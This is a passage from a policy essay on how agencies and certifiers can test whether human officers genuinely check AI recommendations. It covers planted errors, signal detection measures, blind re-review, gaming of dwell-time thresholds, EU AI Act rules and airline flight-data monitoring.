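An agency can test whether an officer would notice a mistake by giving her a case in which it already knows the software is wrong. A pressed button, a ticked form or an opened payslip doesn't show whether she would. The agency can also have a second person decide the same case from scratch, or ask the officer for her own decision before she sees the software's. Each method checks her judgment against something outside the log, so she can't score well just by waiting and clicking.

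Planted errors are usually the quickest way to estimate a catch rate, and vendors have started to recommend them. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, calls them "the only direct test of whether anyone is looking". That overstates it, because a second review can test the same thing using the software's real errors.

### How to plant an error

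The best worked example comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. Half showed a cancer, and half came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

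A benefits agency could do something similar in four steps:

1. **Build realistic mistakes.** Staff take a closed claim whose correct outcome they know and give it a wrong recommendation of a kind the software might really produce, such as one based on averaged income. They change the claimant's name and details and make sure the papers still agree with one another. Evans and colleagues invented names, birth dates and record numbers but kept each woman's true year of birth.
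2. **Mix them in unannounced.** The cases arrive at random times and at a low rate, together with correct cases disguised in the same way. Without the correct ones, an officer who learned to spot the disguise would know that the software was wrong.
3. **Score both kinds of case.** The agency counts how many planted errors the officer corrects and how many correct recommendations she overrides.
4. **Remove them before they cause harm.** A hold stops any letter or change of payment from going out, whatever the officer decides. Evans and colleagues blocked the inserted mammograms from official interpretation, and told radiologists about an insertion only if they tried to file an abnormal report.

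Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses errors, the deployer respond with a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. This gives the reviewer less reason to fear the test than a bad mark would.

### Why the catch rate needs a second number

An officer who reverses every recommendation catches every planted error. To tell her apart from a careful officer, an agency also needs the false override rate, which is how often an officer reverses correct recommendations. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into measures of sensitivity and criterion, which distinguished better umpiring from a shift in the strike zone. The theory assumes that each case leaves the officer with some doubt, that her doubt tends to be greater when the software is wrong, and that she overrides when her doubt exceeds a fixed level, her criterion.

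If *H* is her catch rate and *F* is the share of correct outputs she overrides, then

sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means greater sensitivity, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to override. The formulas assume that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of recommendation, which is rarely exactly true.

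Here are three invented officers, each with 1,000 cases of which the software gets 50 wrong:

| Officer | Catch rate | False overrides | *d′* | *c* | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to override | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 | 39 |
| Quick to override | 83% | 9% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 94 |
| Overrides freely | 83% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 484 |

The slow officer tells errors from correct recommendations as well as the quick one does, and leaves far fewer wrong decisions because correct recommendations greatly outnumber errors. An agency that looked only at catch rates would still rank the slow officer worst and the last two officers equal. The quick officer would be the better choice only if missing an error did about six times as much harm as creating one. This might be true if a missed error leaves a family without income and a false override costs the agency a small payment.

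### How many planted errors are enough?

A catch rate based on a few planted errors is very uncertain. For a true catch rate *p* and *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 planted errors. Comparing two officers is harder still. If each faces 50 planted errors, their scores have to differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

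If planted errors make up 2% of the queue and an officer decides 60 cases a day, she would need more than 300 working days to see 370 of them. Twenty officers would see that many in about three weeks, which is enough to score the office. But each officer would have seen only 18 or 19, so her own score would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The disguised correct cases add to the work. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study saw about eight inserted mammograms each, so the study could measure the whole practice but showed almost nothing about any one radiologist.

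Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but it would also change how people review.

### The effect of rarity

Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half of the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in ordinary work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the practice had missed. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in ordinary work, a difference that could be due to chance.

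Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to rarity. Even with the insertions, cancers made up only about 1% of the ordinary work, up from about 0.3%, and people who rarely find something become less ready to report it. But the session also took place in a laboratory, and everyone knew it was a test, so the study can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being tested. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should care more about what seem to be real patients.

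Broader research on visual search supports them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while the change in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices, so experienced officers are less likely to escape the effect.

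The problem may get worse when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a baggage-screening phone game and found that players were very poor at detecting such items. Detection varied logarithmically with frequency, so it fell by a similar amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

An agency therefore has to trade the precision of its catch rate against how well that rate reflects normal review. If its software errs in 1% of cases and it plants errors in another 20%, it will soon have a precise rate, but its officers will have learned to expect errors. If it plants them in only 0.5%, officers will review much as they normally do, but the agency will wait a long time for a useful estimate.

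Planting many errors is also a doubtful way to improve reviewers. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planting tumours with having two people read every image, at the same workload. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, searched for simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of images. Planting raised that to 44%, and participants knew why the extra tumours were there. Participants found more of the real targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled, and their sensitivity was about the same as under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the idea into clinics, but they advised against a trial.

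### False threats at the airport

Airports have used planted errors for years in a system called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the system can alert the screener at once, and no real weapon has got through security. Many countries require the system, partly to keep screeners used to seeing threats and partly to measure how well they detect them.

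Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate on projected images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. This is closer to certification than anything in the mammogram research. But a hit rate by itself would also reward a screener who flagged too many bags.

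Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats. They had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked wrongly placed or because no attacker would have put it there. A typical example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

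Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate overstates how often screeners would find real ones. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88% hit rate, because the American test was in another country and covered whole checkpoints, where items can get through for reasons unrelated to the X-ray. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat the hit rate as the chance of stopping a bomb.

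The score is more trustworthy for comparing people. Screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate threat-detection certification test. An agency could similarly identify which officers need help by using planted errors, even if the errors were somewhat too easy and the office's average score was therefore too high.

### When people recognise the test

A test that people can recognise measures how they behave when they know they are being tested. Companies that pay online workers to label data often check the work by mixing in questions with known answers. Good answers are expensive to prepare, so the set of test questions is usually small. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that workers can identify likely test questions by pooling what they have seen. In simulations based on real work records, these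 workers could skip half or more of the work and still pass.

Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues gave 244 people a labelling job and marked the test questions for some of them. Workers with reliable markings spent longer on the test questions but did not neglect the others. Their overall accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4% for workers without markings. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. Workers with unreliable markings behaved much like those without any.

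This shows that recognising a test doesn't always lead to cheating. But the employer had openly supplied the markings for a short experiment, and an officer with 40 claims waiting has a stronger reason to save her attention for the cases that count.

Officers wouldn't need software to share what they know. They might hear about a strange claim over lunch and recognise it the following week. An officer who does the job well might also find out by telephoning the claimant in a planted case and discovering that there is no such person. Using each planted case only once and arranging for someone to answer the phone would help, but would cost money. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of the labelling job in their example.

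The deployer can spoil the test more easily than its officers can. It can plant obvious errors, schedule them for the quietest hour of the week, or warn the office in advance.

### Blind re-review

Blind re-review avoids the problem of making planted errors realistic because it uses the software's own errors. The agency draws a random sample of finished cases, and a second officer decides each one from the original papers without seeing the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If the two officers disagree, a third person has to settle the case, because the second officer may be wrong. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, protects patients in a similar way, with two radiologists viewing each mammogram and a third resolving disagreements.

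Blind re-review requires many more cases than planting errors does. If the software errs 5% of the time, the agency has to re-review about 7,400 cases to find 370 errors, even if the second officer catches every one. At four minutes per case, that would take almost 500 hours. Reviewing 370 planted errors would take about 25 hours, plus the time to build them.

Real second officers also miss things. Suppose the software makes 50 errors and the first officer catches 30. If the second officer is equally good and her misses are unrelated to the first officer's, she also finds 30, of which the first officer caught 18. The agency correctly calculates the first officer's catch rate as 18 out of 30, or 60%. But suppose both officers had the same trainer and overlook many of the same errors. The second officer's 30 might then include 27 that the first officer caught, and the agency would calculate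 90%.

In that example, 17 errors escape both officers, while only 8 would escape if their misses were unrelated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general rule for a program's author and its tester, and the same arithmetic applies to two reviewers:

chance that both fail = (first failure rate × second failure rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much they fail on the same cases. It is zero when their misses are unrelated and 0.18 for the two officers with the same trainer. Chen and Howe cite earlier research suggesting that shared misses are a real danger, since when one person misses a target in a visual search, a second tends to miss it too.

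*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If re-review suggests that officers miss 40% of the software's errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. The planted errors may then be too easy, or the officers may share the software's blind spots. Either way, the agency shouldn't rely on the planted-error score alone.

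A lazy second officer can game the method by approving whatever seems normal, because most decisions are correct and she will usually match them. Colleagues may also overlook one another's mistakes, particularly if they expect to swap roles next month. A manager can leave embarrassing cases out of the sample or let the second officer see the earlier decision. Adding planted errors to the sample would expose a second officer who wasn't checking the cases, but not a manager who had left cases out.

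### Deciding before the AI does

An agency can also have officers record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. For example, an officer reads the payslips and records "keep paying", then sees the software's recommendation to suspend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen, and to leave a record for auditors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think first reduced their over-reliance on AI.

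The agency can use the officer's two recorded decisions to tell whether she would have caught an error alone and whether she gave up a correct answer after seeing the software's. Someone still has to establish the correct answer, through a planted error or a re-review. The officer also has to review every case in full, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. The method is a poor fit for coding agents because a programmer can't judge a command before the agent has proposed it.

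Having people record an answer before they see the AI's doesn't guarantee a good final answer. The freelancers in Almog's study all did this, and they still rejected useful advice when someone could see how much they relied on the AI.

An officer in a hurry can enter "keep paying" for every claim and then switch to whatever the software recommends. If she knows the software well, she can guess its answer and enter that instead, so that she seems to have reached it independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the share of decisions that have a prior judgment on record, but an officer can reach 100% with one thoughtless click per case. The agency can use the record to test her judgment only if it checks whether her first answers were right.

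### Are these measures immune to reactivity?

Officers also react to being scored on planted errors, but their reaction is more likely to be useful. If they can't tell which cases are tests and the agency also counts false overrides, the surest way to raise their score is to do the work better. Real claimants benefit from that effort, so planted errors are in principle a better target than any of the three behavioural signals.

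The benefit may not extend beyond the kind of error the agency plants. In laboratory searches that Chen and Howe describe, people got better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared often, but showing them a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun. If an agency always plants averaged incomes, its officers may become excellent at spotting them but no better at noticing that the software has confused two people with the same name.

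Officers may also stay alert only while tests are frequent. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. However, Chen and Howe cite other experiments in which the effect of such a burst of threats wore off within a few dozen trials. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* adds that, of several remedies tried in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts improved the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. A good score after a week of heavy testing could therefore soon stop being accurate.

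Regular testing seems to work better. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports experiments with online workers who knew which questions were tests. Testing them both at the start and at intervals kept the quality of their work higher than doing only one, and attaching warnings and bonuses to the results improved it further. This is encouraging evidence for attaching consequences to tests, but the workers were marking objects in pictures, a task where they could see what a good answer looks like.

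Feedback can also shift an officer's criterion without making her better at detecting errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less ready to report rare targets when they learned the result of every trial, probably because most results confirmed that nothing was there. They also describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. An agency that tells officers only about the planted errors they missed could get a similar excess of overrides. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people also shift their criterion when someone observes them searching.

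An agency can check whether its officers are learning the job or just the test by not planting one kind of error for a while. Suppose officers at first catch 60% of both averaged incomes and mistaken identities. The agency plants only averaged incomes for a year, then plants both again. If officers now catch 80% of the averaged incomes but still only 60% of the mistaken identities, they have probably learned to spot the kind of error used in the test rather than to review better overall. With 50 planted errors of each kind, a 20-point gap would be barely statistically significant.

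## How could a certifier use behavioural records without spoiling them?

A certifier with enough money could plant errors and re-review cases in every office, and largely ignore the log. But both methods are slow and expensive, while the log already covers every case, so most certifiers will want to use it. How they use it affects how informative it will be a year later.

### A pass mark or a warning light

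Dwell time is strong evidence only when reviews are very short, so a certifier would do better to use it as a warning sign than as a pass mark. If a benefits agency's reviews were too short for anyone to have read the file, the certifier would open an inquiry, but it would give no credit for longer reviews. With a pass mark, it would instead certify the agency if its average review lasted at least, for example, 60 seconds.

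Until October 2019, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, used pass marks for time to set its payments to nursing homes. It paid more for patients who received more therapy, with the top tier starting at 720 minutes a week and the next at 500. According to CMS (2014), the agency that runs Medicare, the share of patient assessments recording 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5% in 2005 to 33% in 2013. Eli's Rehab Report, a trade publication, reports that 65% of top-tier assessments recorded between 720 and 730 minutes, and 51% of those in the next tier between 500 and 510. Patients' medical needs are very unlikely to cluster just above the payment thresholds.

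The extra minutes may often have been real therapy, unlike the minutes an officer spends waiting with a file open. *Skilled Nursing Facility Characteristics Associated With Financially Motivated Therapy* (2020) notes that earlier research had linked intensive therapy to better outcomes, so some patients could do worse under the new payment system. But the minutes had become a poor guide to how much therapy a patient needed. Skilled Nursing News' *Therapy Intensity Linked to Lower Readmission Rates, Better Outcomes* (2021) reports that Medicare presented the new system as a way to crack down on fraudulent therapy. Medicare removed the reward for minutes instead of looking for a better threshold.

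A threshold for triggering an inquiry can also become a target. If officers learn that the certifier investigates any review under ten seconds, they will take at least ten. This does less damage than a 60-second pass mark, as long as an office gains nothing by avoiding inquiries and still has to show that it catches errors. The inquiry should also start with the cases rather than the officer. Suppose an agency completes 300,000 reviews a year and one in 150 is impossibly short. The certifier could pick 100 of those 2,000 cases at random and have someone decide them again. An officer who decided quickly because she had cleared the same claimant the day before would have nothing to fear.

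Deployers can fairly complain that behavioural records used only as warnings don't establish how much oversight is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted this kind of certainty when it asked Colorado for "objective indicators" of human involvement. A certifier can provide it by publishing the catch rate and staffing it requires, without publishing a required dwell time.

### How much to tell the people being scored

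Keeping thresholds secret probably delays gaming without preventing it. An officer can't aim for a threshold she doesn't know, but if her supervisor questions her about every nine-second review and never about a twelve-second one, she will soon guess where it is. A vendor that supplies logging software to a hundred agencies can work it out by comparing those that passed with those that failed, so secrecy probably also helps deployers that can afford well-informed vendors. Vague rules may also backfire, as they did in the laboratory study where people cheated more under a machine whose workings were unclear.

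The law also limits secrecy. In the EU, the GDPR requires employers to tell workers what personal data they collect and why, and to give workers a copy of that data on request. German works councils, which represent employees, have a say in whether employers introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Under the AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace.

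These rules make it hard to hide the scoring, though they don't clearly require an employer to reveal the exact cut-off for an inquiry. But if software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as dismissing an officer, the GDPR entitles the officer to meaningful information about the logic involved. The employer would then struggle to justify withholding the cut-off.

A certifier can avoid most of this conflict by publishing what the log records, who sees it, what consequences may follow, and how many cases it re-reviews. It should keep secret only which cases it will pick and which errors it has planted. An officer who knows that someone will re-review one in 50 of her decisions, but not which ones, can't do much with that knowledge except take care over all of them.

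### Is the scoring tool itself high-risk?

A deployer might use AI to score its overseers. Point 4(b) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act lists monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work among the uses that make an AI system high-risk. A model that has learned to recognise inattentive officers from their clicks is probably an AI system under the act, but a simple timer, or a formula that a person wrote to count clicks, probably isn't.

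Such a model would almost certainly be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, "monitor and evaluate" means "monitor or evaluate", and it applies even if the result doesn't affect anyone's pay or hours. Performance includes speed and quality of work, and behaviour includes following workplace rules. The supplier can't make the tool low-risk just by having a person check the scores.

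The draft leaves three ways out:

- **Legal duties only.** Point 4(b) doesn't cover a system that an employer uses exclusively to meet external legal or regulatory obligations, provided the employer doesn't also use it to judge workers. The Commission's example is logging financial transactions to comply with rules on market abuse.
- **Alerts to the worker only.** A tool that helps people do their job and flags possible problems only to them is not high-risk, provided it isn't designed to push them to be more productive. An officer could get a message that she is about to decide without opening the payslips, as long as her employer never sees it.
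- **Compiling without judging.** A separate exemption can cover a tool that only organises existing records, such as attendance reports. However, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that this exemption is not available for profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour. An attention score for a named officer would be profiling.

The exception for legal duties looks the most useful to a certifier. It might cover a log that a regulator requires, but it is less likely to cover one that a deployer keeps to win a voluntary certificate or a contract. The deployer would also lose the exception once a supervisor used the tool to compare officers. On this reading, European law gives deployers a reason to keep certification separate from managing workers.

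The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Deployers also have more time to prepare, because the postponement the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Annex III duties will now start on 2 December 2027. From then on, a high-risk scoring tool will need human overseers of its own, who must be able to disregard its scores.

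### How airlines learn from pilots' mistakes

The aviation industry has long recorded what people do at work while keeping most of the record from those who could punish them. In a flight-data monitoring programme, an airline collects recordings from routine flights and uses software to search them for events such as a plane descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute on its approach to landing.

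American airlines and pilots' groups supported these programmes but refused to keep taking part unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to use the data against them. The FAA at first wanted to keep the right to use the data to make airlines fix problems, but gave this up after most commenters objected. Its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars it from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

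The arrangement has four main parts:

1. The airline removes details that could identify the crew. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains that a "gatekeeper", usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can restore them for a limited time. Nobody may question a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement.
2. The FAA receives only statistics that combine many flights.
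3. The FAA uses the trends to decide where to send inspectors. It can still punish violations that the inspectors find for themselves.
4. The airline must correct safety problems that the data reveal. If it doesn't, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and the airline loses the protection for data it collects afterwards.

Pilots seem to accept this. Jangelis (2026), writing for the largest airline pilots' union, supports the programme and says the plans airlines submit for approval help build trust.

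The programme's value became clear after a fatal crash in 2014, when the crew of a private Gulfstream jet tried to take off with the flight controls locked. A routine check would have revealed the problem. Insurance Journal's *Corporate Pilots Often Neglect Required Safety Checks* (2016) reports that these pilots had not completed the check on 174 of the 176 flights on the plane's recorder.

The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, gathered anonymous flight data to find out how common this was for its *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). NBAA announced that about 15% of 143,756 flights began after only a partial check and another 2% without a valid one. Operators would have been far less willing to share such figures if the FAA could have penalised them for every flight. According to Insurance Journal,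 the share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.8% to 1.5% after details of the crash emerged. Pilots may have been responding to the crash, since the anonymous data did not expose them to punishment.

Anonymity also meant that nobody could establish why so many pilots had skipped the check, as the aviation magazine Flying points out. Flight recorders have an advantage over oversight logs, because they capture the controls moving all the way in each direction, which is most of the check. Protecting a log from misuse may stop people from gaming it, but it can't make a click better evidence of thought.

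### Can certification keep learning and punishment apart?

A benefits agency could copy much of this. Its software would replace officers' names with codes, a colleague chosen by the officers would hold the key linking codes to names, and the certifier would see only figures for the whole office. The certifier would lose little information, since it takes a very long time to measure one officer's catch rate precisely. FAA guidance says that combined data have been more useful than data from single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. In an office of three people, though, the codes would do little to hide officers' identities.

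A more serious difficulty is that the FAA's rule protects the airline as well as its pilots, whereas a certifier has to pass or fail the deployer. If the figures in the log decide the result, managers will press the whole office to improve them, even if nobody can identify individual officers.

Certification can keep learning separate from punishment only if the behavioural figures don't decide who passes. The certifier could require the agency to run a monitoring programme and act on what it finds. It could base its own decision on planted errors, re-reviewed cases and working conditions. An agency that found its officers weren't opening bank statements and fixed the screen would do better than one that reported perfect figures and had never changed anything.

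Protecting logs from enforcement would be hard to accept for a family whose payments an officer stopped after a four-second review, and they have a strong claim to see the record of that decision. EPIC, an American privacy group, already argues that many of Colorado's draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility, and this protection could give them another way to do so.

One compromise is to let the claimant and the regulator see who made the decision, on what evidence and for what reasons, while keeping the detailed timings within the monitoring programme. But Colorado's draft required deployers to include timestamps in their records of a second review, so dividing the record this way might not be possible everywhere.

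A private certifier can't prevent a court or regulator from demanding a log. An act of Congress and a regulation backed the FAA's protection, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also withholds from the public the data the agency receives. Overseers of AI have no comparable protection, so a certifier should not promise them that their logs will never be used against them.

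Any protection should also exclude deliberate faking, as the FAA's does. An officer who often decides too quickly may need help or fewer cases, but one who writes a script to open the files is deceiving the agency.

### Looking for signs of gaming

A certifier can search a log for patterns that honest work is unlikely to produce. In an invented example, an agency introduces a 60-second minimum for each review and compares 10,000 reviews from the month before with 10,000 from the month after.

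| Dwell time | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 seconds | 5,000 | 200 | −4,800 |
| 60–69 seconds | 700 | 5,000 | +4,300 |
| 70–79 seconds | 650 | 900 | +250 |
| 80 seconds or more | 3,650 | 3,900 | +250 |

The number of reviews under 60 seconds fell by 4,800, and the number between 60 and 69 seconds rose by 4,300. If officers had begun to read the files, their times should have spread out more, since some files take 70 seconds to read and others take three minutes. Even a certifier who saw only the second month would notice that 5,000 reviews took 60 to 69 seconds and only 900 took 70 to 79.

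The bunching doesn't prove that officers were idle, since a locked approve button would produce it too. The certifier could check whether the office catches more planted errors than before. If it doesn't, the extra seconds have probably achieved nothing.

Researchers have used the same idea to study nursing homes. *Is More Always Better?*, which covered 934,677 patients in 13,949 facilities, treated therapy that exceeded a payment threshold by ten minutes or less as a sign of financial motivation. This measure, called thresholding, is more useful for judging a facility than a patient, since some patients do need that amount of therapy. Similarly, a certifier should ask for an explanation of 4,000 reviews lasting 63 seconds each, though a single one would be unremarkable.

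Another warning sign is dwell time that doesn't rise with the difficulty of the case, as in the time-based signature that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. But a file's page count is only a rough guide to difficulty, and an experienced officer may know which two pages of a 40-page appeal matter.

A deployer that knows about both checks could defeat them with a small change to its software. The approve button could unlock after a random delay of 60 to 150 seconds, plus five seconds per page. Approval times would then no longer bunch at 60 seconds and would rise with the length of the file, even if the officers spent the whole delay looking at their phones. To detect this, the certifier would have to inspect the software or ask officers in confidence what they do while the button is locked.

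It is much harder to disguise overrides that have nothing to do with the AI's errors. Suppose a certifier plants 200 errors, and officers override 6% of them and 5% of correct recommendations. The margin of error on the 6% is about 3 percentage points, so the office could well be overriding at random. To fake a better result, the deployer would have to know which recommendations were wrong, in which case it could correct them instead. However, a deployer that found out which cases the certifier planted could still fake the result.

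This check requires the certifier to measure the catch rate, but the log may still help explain a bad result. If false overrides doubled in the month after a manager set a quota, the certifier can ask the manager about the quota.

### Inspecting the conditions instead

A certifier can also check, without scoring the officers, whether they have enough time to review cases carefully. Suppose ten officers handle 1,500 cases a day between them and each has seven hours for reviews, which leaves 2.8 minutes per case. If a careful review takes four minutes on average, the office needs at least 15 officers, whatever its logs record. The certifier can get the number of cases from the agency's records, the number of officers from its payroll, and the average review time from a trial in which independent reviewers decide a sample of cases.

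Officers' authority to disagree with the software is harder to inspect, but the certifier can log in with a junior officer's permissions and try to reverse a test case. It can also read the performance targets, which at naviHealth would have revealed the pressure to agree with the algorithm, and find out what happened to the officers who disagreed most often.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other conditions a certifier could check, such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody oversees an AI if they would benefit personally from its being approved. These measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so they can still help when a tired reviewer no longer notices her own mistakes.

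Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, what authority they have and how much time they get. They tried it in four fields, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that the company had given oversight to two people without making clear who was responsible for what, so each might have left the job to the other.

Good conditions make careful review possible, but officers with plenty of time and full authority may still approve everything, so the certifier also needs to know how many errors they catch. Deployers can also fake some of the conditions. A policy that gives officers authority is easy to write, and an agency could borrow staff for the week of the inspection. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria. But if the certifier checks payroll and case numbers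 for the whole year, the simplest way for the agency to look well staffed is to employ enough officers.

### The measures compared

The table applies to cases where a certificate or a job depends on the result. "Cost to fake" means the effort required by the easiest shortcut available to the officer or the deployer.

| Measure | Cost to fake | What remains informative once scored | Defensible use |
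|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Very low: wait, or lock the button | Times too short for reading the file | Opening an inquiry into those cases |
| Override rate | One click for the officer, but possibly a wrong decision for the claimant | A rate too low for the office to be catching most of the AI's errors | A reason to measure the catch rate, never a quota |
| Evidence-opening | About a second per file, or a script | Files that nobody opened | Finding documents that are hard to reach, or opening an inquiry |
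| Planted errors, with false overrides counted | High if nobody can recognise the tests, low if the deployer plants them itself | Skill at finding the kinds of error planted | Certifying an office, if an outsider plants varied errors |
| Blind re-review | Moderate: colleagues must cover for one another, or a manager must choose the sample | Errors that the second officer notices and the first missed | Certifying an office, if the certifier draws the sample |
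| Decision recorded before the AI's | One careless click | Whether first answers are right, if someone checks them | Training, and finding out who gives up correct answers |
| Time allowed and workload | Extra salaries, if the certifier checks the whole year | Whether officers have time for careful review | A minimum condition for certification |
| Authority to disagree | Low on paper, higher if the certifier tests permissions and reads targets | Whether officers can reverse the AI without being punished | A minimum condition for certification |
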